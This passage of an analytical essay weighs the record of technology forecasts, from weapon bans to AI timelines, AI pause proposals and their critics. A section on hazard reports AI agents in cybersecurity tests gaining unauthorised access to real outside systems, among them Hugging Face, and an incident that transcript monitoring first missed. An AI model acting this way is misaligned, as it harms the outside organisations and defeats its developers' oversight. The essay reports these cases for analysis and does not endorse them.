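- In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, brought their dates slightly closer again, after adding new methods that used companies' revenue and the speed-up that programmers got from AI.
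- In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They meant AI that would serve a company better on its own than the world's best human researchers would without AI.

They calculated from METR's figures that AI was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7, which put this acceleration five months ahead of their scenario. Even their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had put the chance of that below 4 per cent. A result this surprising may mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. They looked for faults in the model and reached no firm conclusion. The measurement is equally suspect, because METR's range is wide and a true figure near 1.3 would not have been very surprising. Their simpler methods also give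 different dates, from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The most alarming current forecast therefore depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, and most of the evidence behind that estimate is secret.

### The sceptics in November 2026

Understanding AI describes encounters in 2025 with people at the other extreme, who thought AI was practically useless, not just overhyped. Customers pay $100 billion a year for AI, so they evidently find it useful. The more careful sceptics never claimed AI was useless, and their position has changed.

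In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expected AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They called AI transformative and took seriously the prospect of it automating AI research, but they expected its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations changed. In medicine, for example, they argued that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still pass clinical trials that take years, so cures will arrive slowly unless somebody finds a faster way to test them.

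The forecast of slow effects is therefore the same as in 2025, but it no longer depends on doubts about how good AI will become. This makes it more robust, and also harder to refute with a test score. It fits the small effects on jobs and growth so far, but that is little evidence that it is more accurate than the opposing forecast. Nearly everyone forecast small effects by 2026, and the two sides' forecasts differ only for later years.

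Kapoor and colleagues still make one claim about capability, that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers from its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. The successes in mathematics fit this pattern, because other people can check a proof. OpenAI's results fit it less well, because the agents failed at most of the work on code for running a model, even though it is fairly easy to check whether such code works and how fast it is. If later agents write papers that reviewers accept, Kapoor and colleagues will have been wrong on the point that matters most to "AI 2027". They plan to repeat the test regularly.

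### Evidence on hazard

Expecting rapid progress does not mean expecting disaster, and the record of hazard forecasts is much thinner. In the 2022 tournament the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, in September 2026 a leading industry researcher put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10 per cent, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Some writers think such a catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence.

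Only the catastrophe itself could settle which of these estimates is right, and forecasters' accuracy on other questions does not help in choosing between them. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate the tournament's participants were on the first 38 questions and how much long-term risk they expected. The superforecasters' errors about AI test scores are therefore a weak reason to reject their lower estimate of the danger.

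Biologists in the 1970s had a similar problem, and made progress by testing separate steps in the sequence of events they feared. In a common version of the sequence for AI, a system becomes capable of enormous damage, acts against its developers' intentions, and people cannot stop it.

There is now evidence about AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four comparable cases from its own tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had mistakenly connected the test to the open internet. The four cases were therefore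 partly due to human error. They also show how hard it is to notice such behaviour, since Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four, which had happened in January.

These incidents are evidence against the expectation that developers would keep reliable control of their systems during testing, but they do not confirm the forecast of a catastrophe, because they did not cause one.

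The evidence about capability was more reassuring in 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The three METR researchers agreed that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, which may change. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They had only the company's own report as evidence, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

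*E. coli* K-12 was also safe because it was weak, but nobody was trying to make it stronger, whereas AI companies are spending heavily to remove the limits that reassured METR. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was similarly qualified. In November, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

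OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the growing dangers of AI when the company announced its research intern, and called for a voluntary slowdown and compulsory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Lifland and colleagues likewise want the industry to pause before anyone builds a superhuman AI researcher. These hazard forecasts come from well-informed people and remain untested.

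### Claims that are still open

| Claim | Source | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | End of 2027 |
| Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | "AI 2027", as the likeliest course of events | End of 2027 |
| An automated AI researcher | OpenAI | March 2028 |
| Something else replaces language models | LeCun, 2025 | January 2030 at the latest |
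| Human-level AI by 2030: 1% (superforecasters) or 9% (experts) | The 2022 tournament | 2030 |
| Large social and economic effects take decades | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | No date, but much faster effects would refute it |
| AI might kill all humans | Many, with probabilities from under 1% to near certainty | No agreed date |

Superintelligence is the most important of these and the hardest to score. Nobody has built AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so predictions that it would not arrive within the year have been right every year so far, as they nearly always are for a new technology. The forecasts for 2027 are specific enough that they could soon be proved wrong. But Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent, so neither outcome would prove them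 badly wrong on its own.

People may also disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived. AI already surpasses nearly every mathematician at some kinds of problem but fails at routine engineering, so a company could cite the mathematics to announce superintelligence while its critics cited the engineering failures. The organisers of the 2022 tournament foresaw a similar dispute over artificial general intelligence, and their question for 2030 asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that it exists. That will produce a clear answer, but one that depends partly on Bostrom's own judgement.

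## Why forecasters erred: explanations tested against the cases

An explanation of forecasting errors is most useful if it can be used to predict the direction of an error before the outcome is known. Six explanations come up in these debates: interest, secrecy, confusing physical possibility with control, neglecting usefulness and cost, neglecting civilian spread, and shifting definitions. Supporting cases are easy to find for each, and counterexamples are nearly as easy to find.

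### Interest

Supporters of a ban gain if people think a weapon is near, and opponents gain if people think it is far off. The British Ministry of Defence's forecasts about autonomous weapons fit this pattern, becoming much more dismissive between 2011 and 2017 as Britain came to oppose a treaty.

Two cases do not fit the explanation that forecasters slanted their forecasts to suit their interests. Human Rights Watch wanted urgent action in 2012, which gave it a reason to predict an early date, but the date it gave turned out to be too late. In 1974 the Pentagon had a reason to exaggerate its weather weapons, but it reported in secret that it had almost none.

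A speaker's interest can also explain errors in either direction, which makes it a weak guide. A campaigner may gain by calling a weapon distant, because governments find it easier to give up something no army owns. A government that fears a weapon may exaggerate its prospects. The American research institute CNAS (2022) notes that powerful countries have tried to ban weapons that might upset the existing order, and Britain's 1907 vote to ban bombing from the air looks like an example. A speaker's interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it often doesn't show which way the claim is wrong.

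### Secrecy

People outside a secret programme have to guess how far it has got. Secrecy led most governments to underestimate blinding lasers, which they dismissed as science fiction in 1986, when British warships already carried a laser for dazzling pilots. It probably had the opposite effect on the CIA, which in 1987 expected far more from Soviet laser programmes than the Soviet Union fielded.

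Secrecy does not explain why forecasts about recombinant DNA were wrong. Biologists published their methods and discussed the dangers openly, but many still overestimated the risk. AI companies also publish their systems' scores on standard tests, yet nearly everyone's forecasts of those scores were too low.

Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, a paper revised in May 2026, uses secrecy to explain why states so rarely ban a weapon before anyone has it. A common explanation is that nobody can foresee every harm. Justin Canfil finds this incomplete, because states do sometimes act early, and argues as follows:

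1. A state that is ahead in a new technology hides its progress so that others cannot copy it.
2. Its rivals hide theirs too, so the leader cannot tell how large its lead is.
3. While the lead seems safe, the leader has little reason to give up the technology.
4. By the time the leader learns that a rival is close behind, the technology is usually emerging or already in service. The leader is then stuck in a competition it cannot win.
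5. An early ban appeals only to an unusually far-sighted leader, one with reason to suspect that its lead will be short.

Some invented numbers show why the expected length of the lead matters so much. Suppose a weapon will matter for 20 years. Each year that a state has it alone is worth 10 points to that state, and each year that a rival has it too costs 4. A ban is worth zero. A lead of *L* years is then worth

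10*L* − 4(20 − *L*) = 14*L* − 80

so the state should prefer a ban if it expects to lead for less than about 5.7 years. If it expects a lead of ten years, it values the weapon at 60 points and refuses. If the rival then catches up after three, the state ends up with −38 and would have done better to accept the ban. On this account, a mistaken forecast about a rival can prevent a ban even if everyone is right about the weapon.

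Canfil tests the theory on two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and on new data covering anticipatory agreements since 1850. He reports that the evidence supports the theory, and that arms control mostly concerns technologies at least one side already has. His findings are better evidence about when states agree to bans than about how accurate their forecasts are.

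The declassified American papers on weather weapons partly fit Canfil's theory, because the deputy defence secretary admitted that his department had no idea what the Soviet Union could do. But they also contain a simpler reason for signing, which is that the treaty banned almost nothing the United States knew how to do. Washington accepted a ban on blinding lasers in the same year that a Chinese company put one on sale, as the theory would predict, but Pentagon officials also said they had no military need for such a weapon. Britain fits the theory less well, since in 1907 it wanted to ban bombing from the air because it was behind, not because it expected to lose a lead.

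Secrecy remains an obstacle with AI. War on the Rocks reports that states are reluctant to ban military uses of AI that could give them a large advantage, and unwilling to be open about their sensitive tools. Companies can be secretive too. Anthropic, for example, withheld evidence about the pace of its research because it might help competitors.

### Possibility, control and usefulness

MacDonald most clearly confused what is physically possible with what people can control when he reasoned from the small earthquakes near Denver to large tsunamis made on purpose. Crozier similarly reasoned from steering an airship to aiming its bombs. Both knew that the first step worked but were too optimistic about the next. Joseph Martin, the American delegate in Geneva, avoided the mistake by asking what an attacker would need in practice.

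The Red Cross, by contrast, underestimated control when it thought that soldiers could almost never dazzle people in battle without blinding them. Adjusting its forecast for a general tendency to overestimate control would have made it worse.

Forecasters who warned that terrorists would take up blinding lasers were wrong because they neglected how useful the weapons would be. The lasers were easy to hide but had to compete with guns and bombs. This explanation does not fit hurricane control. Nobody doubted that weakening hurricanes would be useful, and seeding a storm cost little compared with the damage it might prevent. The project failed because of the physics of the clouds.

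Usefulness also depends on who is buying. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change most of the economy slowly, but Lawfare notes that they treat military AI as an exception. Legal risk and institutional habits slow adoption in most civilian work, while armies in several countries are adopting AI as fast as they can. A forecaster who judged demand for autonomous weapons by how quickly hospitals buy software would probably expect the weapons later than they arrive.

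### Civilian spread and shifting definitions

The laser debate fits the explanation that forecasters neglected civilian spread. Campaigners expected others to copy military models, but the cheap lasers came from civilian manufacturers. They had noticed that laser technology was widely available, but still treated armies as the main source of the danger.

The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons does not fit this explanation, because its signatories allowed for cheap, widely available parts. Their forecast of a black market has not yet come true. Such parts made the weapons easier to build but did not make every possible user want one.

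How widely civilians use a technology also affects whether states can agree to ban it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of 24 weapon technologies, and how widely armies and businesses use each one. Both factors matter because inspectors must see enough to catch cheating without learning other secrets.

- Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, so the technology itself creates few obstacles to an agreement.
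- Nuclear technology is harder to classify, but it also has a narrow range of uses. States can therefore accept intensive inspections without exposing much else.
- Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships, but shipyards are full of other secrets. States can manage with limited inspections and their own intelligence.
- Drones and cyber weapons are hard to tell from civilian products and are used everywhere. Agreements have failed to emerge for almost every technology of this kind.

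ENMOD and the laser protocol avoided much of this problem by not requiring routine inspections.

Autonomous weapons already existed under the Pentagon's definition but not under Britain's. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticizes existing rules for not distinguishing weapons that use modern AI from older autonomous ones, and proposes another definition, based on how the weapon behaves. A government that adopted this definition could say that autonomous weapons already existed but that the dangerous kind was new.

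Definitions cannot explain why Todd's forecast for the FrontierMath test was so low, because nobody had to argue about what a mathematics score meant. Shifting definitions often cause disputes over who was wrong, but they less often cause the errors.

### Rules that outlast a wrong forecast

In *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?*, Maas (2019) warns against "jumping the gun", or regulating technologies that people wrongly think are imminent. He also worries that a debate focused on killer robots and human control will produce rules that new technology bypasses. The missile strike on the school in Minab supports this worry, because the AI that investigators linked to it was an intelligence system, not an autonomous weapon.

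ENMOD is an example of the first problem, since it banned artificial tsunamis that no state could make. The mistake did little harm because the treaty did not restrict research or peaceful use. The American rules on recombinant DNA did more harm, because Walter Gilbert's insulin team had to go to a high-containment laboratory in England to take precautions that, in hindsight, were probably unnecessary.

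An early rule can be useful later even if the forecast behind it was wrong, because diplomats and lawyers build new rules from old ones. The St Petersburg agreement of 1868 covered bullets that exploded. Its negotiators did not anticipate the bullets that Britain began making at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, in the 1890s, which expanded inside the body. But critics in Parliament could say in 1898 that the new bullets broke the spirit of the old agreement. The Hague conference banned expanding bullets the next year, partly because they resembled exploding ones, and Britain accepted that ban in 1907.

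Rules on bombing followed a similar course, but much more slowly. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules that forbade bombing meant to terrorise civilians, but no government adopted them. The League of Nations still invoked them in the 1930s when it condemned air raids in Spain and China, and in 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in a case about the atomic bombs. States did not agree on detailed, binding rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977.

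The bullets are a stronger example than the balloon ban of 1899. Air forces destroyed dozens of cities between that ban and the rules of 1977, and nobody can show that the later rules depended on it. The US National Academies make a related point about forecasting in general, which is that a forecast does not have to be accurate to be successful. That is a reasonable defence of acting on an uncertain warning, but it doesn't make the warning more accurate.

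### How ordinary technology forecasts fare

People may forecast all technologies badly, whether or not anyone wants to ban them. Several researchers have checked large collections of old forecasts, and their results depend heavily on how they scored the forecasts.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, examined nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked made a significant difference to accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that this study covered 310 forecasts, and that a follow-up in 2012 extracted 2,279 and could check 1,055 of them.

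Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to technology.

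Kott and Perconti (2018) used a more lenient standard in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge 81 forecasts, most from the 1990s, about what armies would have by 2020. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had tested and qualified such a system, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. The judges could also give partial credit. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel judge 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century.

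| Study | Forecasts checked | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 310, on technology | Within 30 per cent of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, all ten or more years ahead | Within 30 per cent of the horizon | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | Available anywhere by 2020 | 76% on average |
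| Albright | 100, on technology | Panel judged it good and timely | Under 50% |

The scoring rules explain part of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent. Suppose somebody predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success, but the forecast would fail under the 30 per cent rule because the weapon came before 2013. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, and some of the forecasts were easy to get right, such as one that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield. They did not count technologies that arrived unpredicted.

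The choice of documents also affects the measured success rate. Mullins and Fye's team used the same rule, but long-range technology forecasts succeeded more than twice as often in Mullins's sample as in Fye's team's. In Mullins's sample, forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, while those that came from asking experts succeeded in only 10 of 61 cases. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND survey, whose experts expected limited control of regional weather by about 1990.

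An uninformed guess would have succeeded about 21 per cent of the time. The experts' rate was lower, and the statistical test showed only that the shortfall could have been chance. Mullins's conclusion that every method beat an uninformed guess is therefore too generous to the experts.

Both Mullins and Fye's team also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins could calculate a timing error only for events that happened, which were 236 of the 423 in the analysis, so this finding doesn't rule out a general tendency to overestimate technology. A forecast of something that never arrives has no timing error, yet in a debate over a ban it would be the clearest overestimate.

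The studies agree most closely that accuracy varied with the type of technology. Kott and Perconti's judges found 36 of 38 forecasts about information technology at least half right, compared with 30 of 43 about vehicles, weapons and other physical equipment. Albright found a similar difference and suggested that steady trends in the power and cost of computers made them easier to predict. The overestimates of weather control fit this pattern. Recent AI forecasts fit it less well, because forecasters could see the trends and still underestimated progress.

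### Are forecasts in ban debates worse?

People arguing over a ban usually ask experts for their opinion and seldom have a numerical trend to extend. If Mullins is right about methods, the dates they predict should be less reliable than those in ordinary forecasts. But this is hard to check directly, because most claims in these debates would not qualify for Mullins's study.

Mullins left out any forecast that something "may" or "could" happen. That rule excludes the central warning of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA and Human Rights Watch's 2012 statement that autonomous weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years. The sample also contained no forecasts that something would *not* happen, so it provides nothing to compare with the denials that opponents of a ban often make. Kott and Perconti did include a few denials, such as one that armies would not have laser weapons by 2020.

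Some claims could still be scored. Mullins's team wrote a dictionary of vague phrases that defines both "near future" and "coming years" as one to five years. By that definition, the Asilomar organisers correctly predicted weakened bacteria in the near future, since a strain was ready the following year. The CIA's forecast of Soviet blinding lasers in the coming years failed, as did MacDonald's forecast of effective cloud modification within 5 to 15 years.

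There are too few forecasts to establish a success rate. Even if lenient scoring yielded twelve usable forecasts, four of which had succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 10 to 65 per cent. That range includes Mullins's success rates for both expert and trend forecasts. The real uncertainty would be larger, because several people in these debates repeated one another's claims and because historians remember some debates and forget others.

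Whether a forecast is judged correct can also depend on the scoring rule. If Human Rights Watch's experts had said that autonomous weapons *would* arrive between 2032 and 2042, and if the Kargu-2 counts as one, Mullins would have marked the forecast as a failure because the weapon came too early, but Kott and Perconti would have marked it as correct.

Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, found it hard to learn much even from its sample of more than 400 forecasts, partly because there was no baseline. A fair test of forecasts in ban debates would also need a baseline. Researchers could get one by checking how accurately the same experts, in the same years, forecast technologies that nobody wanted to ban, but nobody has yet collected those forecasts.

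## How an argument for or against a pause depends on forecasts

Most arguments for pausing frontier AI combine four claims: a dangerous capability will arrive by some date, it would do great harm, rules take so long to write that the work has to start now, and enough developers would obey a halt. Opponents of a pause answer each claim.

| Question | For a pause | Against a pause | What happened in older debates |
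|---|---|---|---|
| When will the capability arrive? | Soon | Not for a long time | Forecasters erred in both directions |
| How dangerous is it? | Possibly catastrophic | The danger is speculative | Biologists overestimated the risk of gene splicing, while Crozier expected too much accuracy from airships |
| What is the extra time worth? | Rule-makers need it | It would delay benefits that are near | Rules took from seven months to nine years or more |
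| Would a halt hold? | Enough developers would comply | Nobody could enforce it | Biologists complied in 1974, but the gas ban of 1899 did not prevent gas warfare |

The older debates help most with the last two questions, because people negotiating over very different technologies run into similar obstacles. They help least with judging danger, because the biologists' mistake about bacteria gives us little evidence about AI.

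The case for a pause depends on all four claims being true. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. That can still justify a pause, since people insure against much less likely losses, but a supporter who proves only that the capability is near still has three claims to prove.

Either side's forecasts can also weaken its own argument. A supporter who thinks superintelligence is a year away can't easily ask for a treaty that would take nine years. An opponent who says that AI's dangers are distant but its benefits are near has to explain why the beneficial systems would lack the dangerous abilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks both the benefits and the dangers are near. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expected that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten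 years. In the same September essay, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That puts the danger between March and September 2027, although "might be able to" will make the warning hard to score.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes why governments find it hard to time their rules. Early in a technology's life, they can change its course easily but don't know enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time they do know, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, governments easily agreed to ban bombing from balloons in 1899, but found the ban nearly impossible to renew in 1907.

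Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to reverse if they prove wrong. The American rules on recombinant DNA roughly fit this advice, because the NIH began strictly and relaxed them as evidence came in. Collingridge's dilemma has exceptions, such as blinding lasers. Governments banned them in 1995, late enough for officials to believe the weapon was feasible but before any army relied on it.

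Amodei uses the first half of the dilemma to argue that a pause in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have been like investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models. But the second half of the dilemma also applies, because Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and its investors are paying for the kind of work that a pause would stop.

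### Five years, give or take a factor of two

Suppose forecasters expect a dangerous capability in five years but admit they may be off by a factor of two, so it could arrive in anywhere from two and a half to ten years. Suppose also that rule-making starts today. It might take seven months, the time from the biologists' letter of July 1974 to the Asilomar conference, or nine years, the time from the Swedish and Swiss proposal on lasers in 1986 to the protocol of 1995.

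| Capability arrives after | Rules take seven months | Rules take nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | Ready 1 year 11 months early | 6 years 6 months late |
| 5 years | Ready 4 years 5 months early | 4 years late |
| 10 years | Ready 9 years 5 months early | Ready 1 year early |

If rules take seven months, the error in the forecast hardly matters, and governments could even wait almost two years before starting. If rules take nine years, they will be ready in time only if the capability arrives very late. In the central case, a pause would have to delay the capability by four years for the rules to be ready in time.

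Suppose the forecasters put an 80 per cent chance on the range from 2.5 to 10 years, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The nine-year process then has about a 14 per cent chance of finishing in time. ENMOD took just under four years from the Senate's vote for a treaty to the first signatures, and a process of that length would have a nearly 70 per cent chance. In this example, speeding up the diplomacy helps more than improving the forecast.

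Seven months is a flattering figure, however, because Asilomar produced only recommendations. The NIH guidelines came 23 months after the letter.

Some current forecasts leave much less time. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, about 15 months after the essay appeared. If superintelligence arrives in half that time, even a seven-month process would barely finish. Jurkovic therefore ignores slow routes and recommends pressing the companies and the state of California for a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic would lobby the federal government only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

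### Dates, triggers and expiry

A government could start a pause on a fixed date. Everyone would know when to stop work, but an inaccurate forecast would make the date wrong. In the example above, a pause that begins in year four starts 18 months too late if the capability arrives early, and six years too soon if it arrives late.

A pause that starts when AI reaches a measured capability doesn't require forecasting when that will happen, but it does require a good measurement and enough time to react. Suppose a capability doubles every four months and the law sets the trigger at half the dangerous level. If evaluators need three months to test a model and officials need two more to act, developers will reach the dangerous level a month before anyone stops them. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares a similar scheme to driving toward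 a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

The measurement may also be too imprecise. If a law had set its trigger at double the historical speed of progress, METR's range for Anthropic would have been too wide to show whether the company had reached it. Westover adds that nobody yet knows how to prove that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure might approve it anyway.

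A pause that expires limits the harm from a false alarm, which is why the doubters of 1899 could accept one. But it ends whether or not the rules are ready. A two-year pause would be long enough if the rules took seven months to prepare, but if they took nine years, it would end seven years too early.

### The proposals of 2026

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July. They asked for American backing of an international project to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted those tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), so their request depends very little on forecasts. If the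 tools existed, a later decision to slow down might take months instead of years.

The request does not settle when anyone should use them. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that because nobody knows what "pacing" would involve, opponents attack measures that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that might never come.

Amodei (2026) was more specific on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block the training of risky models. The most novel part is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Each big advance would trigger a new wait, which would expire on a set date unless an agency lengthened it.

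Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Estimates of how much time the plan would buy are modest:

- Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculated that a 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.
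- Lifland put the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate.
- Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that the 14-day version would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures rely on modelling by the group behind "AI 2027", so they are not independent. Even so, Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a 15 per cent cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would gain about a year, but they doubt that would be enough.

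Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, with a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. They summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The pause has no fixed length, so it would last seven months if the agency took as long as the Asilomar organisers and nine years if it took as long as the laser negotiators. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass Congress.

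The bill's definitions are a problem. It treats any system that matches human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" as superintelligence, and a prosecutor could argue that current systems already meet that standard. It also prohibits systems with certain "precursor" traits, and the magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. To stop superintelligence before it exists, lawmakers have to ban systems that show earlier signs of it, and the earlier the sign they choose, the larger the number of harmless systems they will ban.

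### Sacks and other critics

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, disputes the motives of those who want a slowdown. He suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" a worried researcher's resignation from Anthropic (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). He also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). The charge is plausible, but the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026), so it would not burden small start-ups. It might still protect the leading companies from competitors that were about to catch up.

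*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same conflict of interest. It points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down, and argues that the industry should not be left to regulate itself.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks also told the companies to slow down on their own if they were worried, and that he wanted product liability to discipline them instead of a system of approvals. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to the others, which probably helps explain why Anthropic adopted 14 days while recommending at least 60. Liability works well when a hacked company can sue, but badly when a catastrophe would bankrupt the defendant or leave nobody to sue. Sacks's preference therefore rests on a forecast that the harm will be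 small enough to repair.

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can make AI safe. Lifland wants to stop research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a year's work would make AI safe, the United States could almost fit a slowdown into that lead. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, and a slowdown that long would require China's agreement. The closest older forecast is the Asilomar organisers' prediction of safer bacteria. The bacteria arrived on time but worked less well than the organisers had hoped.

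Others fear that AI development could not restart after a pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would scare off investors and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in progress. Recombinant DNA research recovered easily from its seven-month pause, but it had hardly any investors at the time.

### Why the older cases may not transfer

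The weapons in these debates had little commercial value. The US Army's entire planned purchase of rifle-mounted lasers would have cost at most $250 million, while customers now pay AI companies about $100 billion a year. A halt that costs so much will be harder to agree on and maintain, however great the danger. There are few leading AI developers, as there were few gene-splicing laboratories in 1974, but those laboratories depended on a few public funders who could insist on rules.

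AI is also a general-purpose technology. The laser protocol still allowed rangefinders, and ENMOD still allowed farmers to seed clouds. But a model that finds security flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for a thief, so banning the dangerous use may require banning the model. Amodei's wait partly avoids this problem, since Anthropic's version allows safety and security work with the new model from the first day.

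Speed matters most for treaties. Diplomats working on autonomous weapons have until the end of 2028 just to write a text, and several AI forecasts are for dates before then. The slowness of past negotiations may therefore show only that a treaty of the usual kind would come too late, which is as much an argument for a faster method as an argument against a pause.

Finally, frontier AI already exists, so evaluators can study today's models and see what they do wrong, whereas the delegates of 1899 had no gas shell to test. The evaluators' hazard forecasts could therefore be better than Mahan's or White's. But the most feared systems would differ from today's in the abilities that make them dangerous, so tests of today's models may not show what those systems would do, just as tests on *E. coli* K-12 could not show how a hardier strain would behave.
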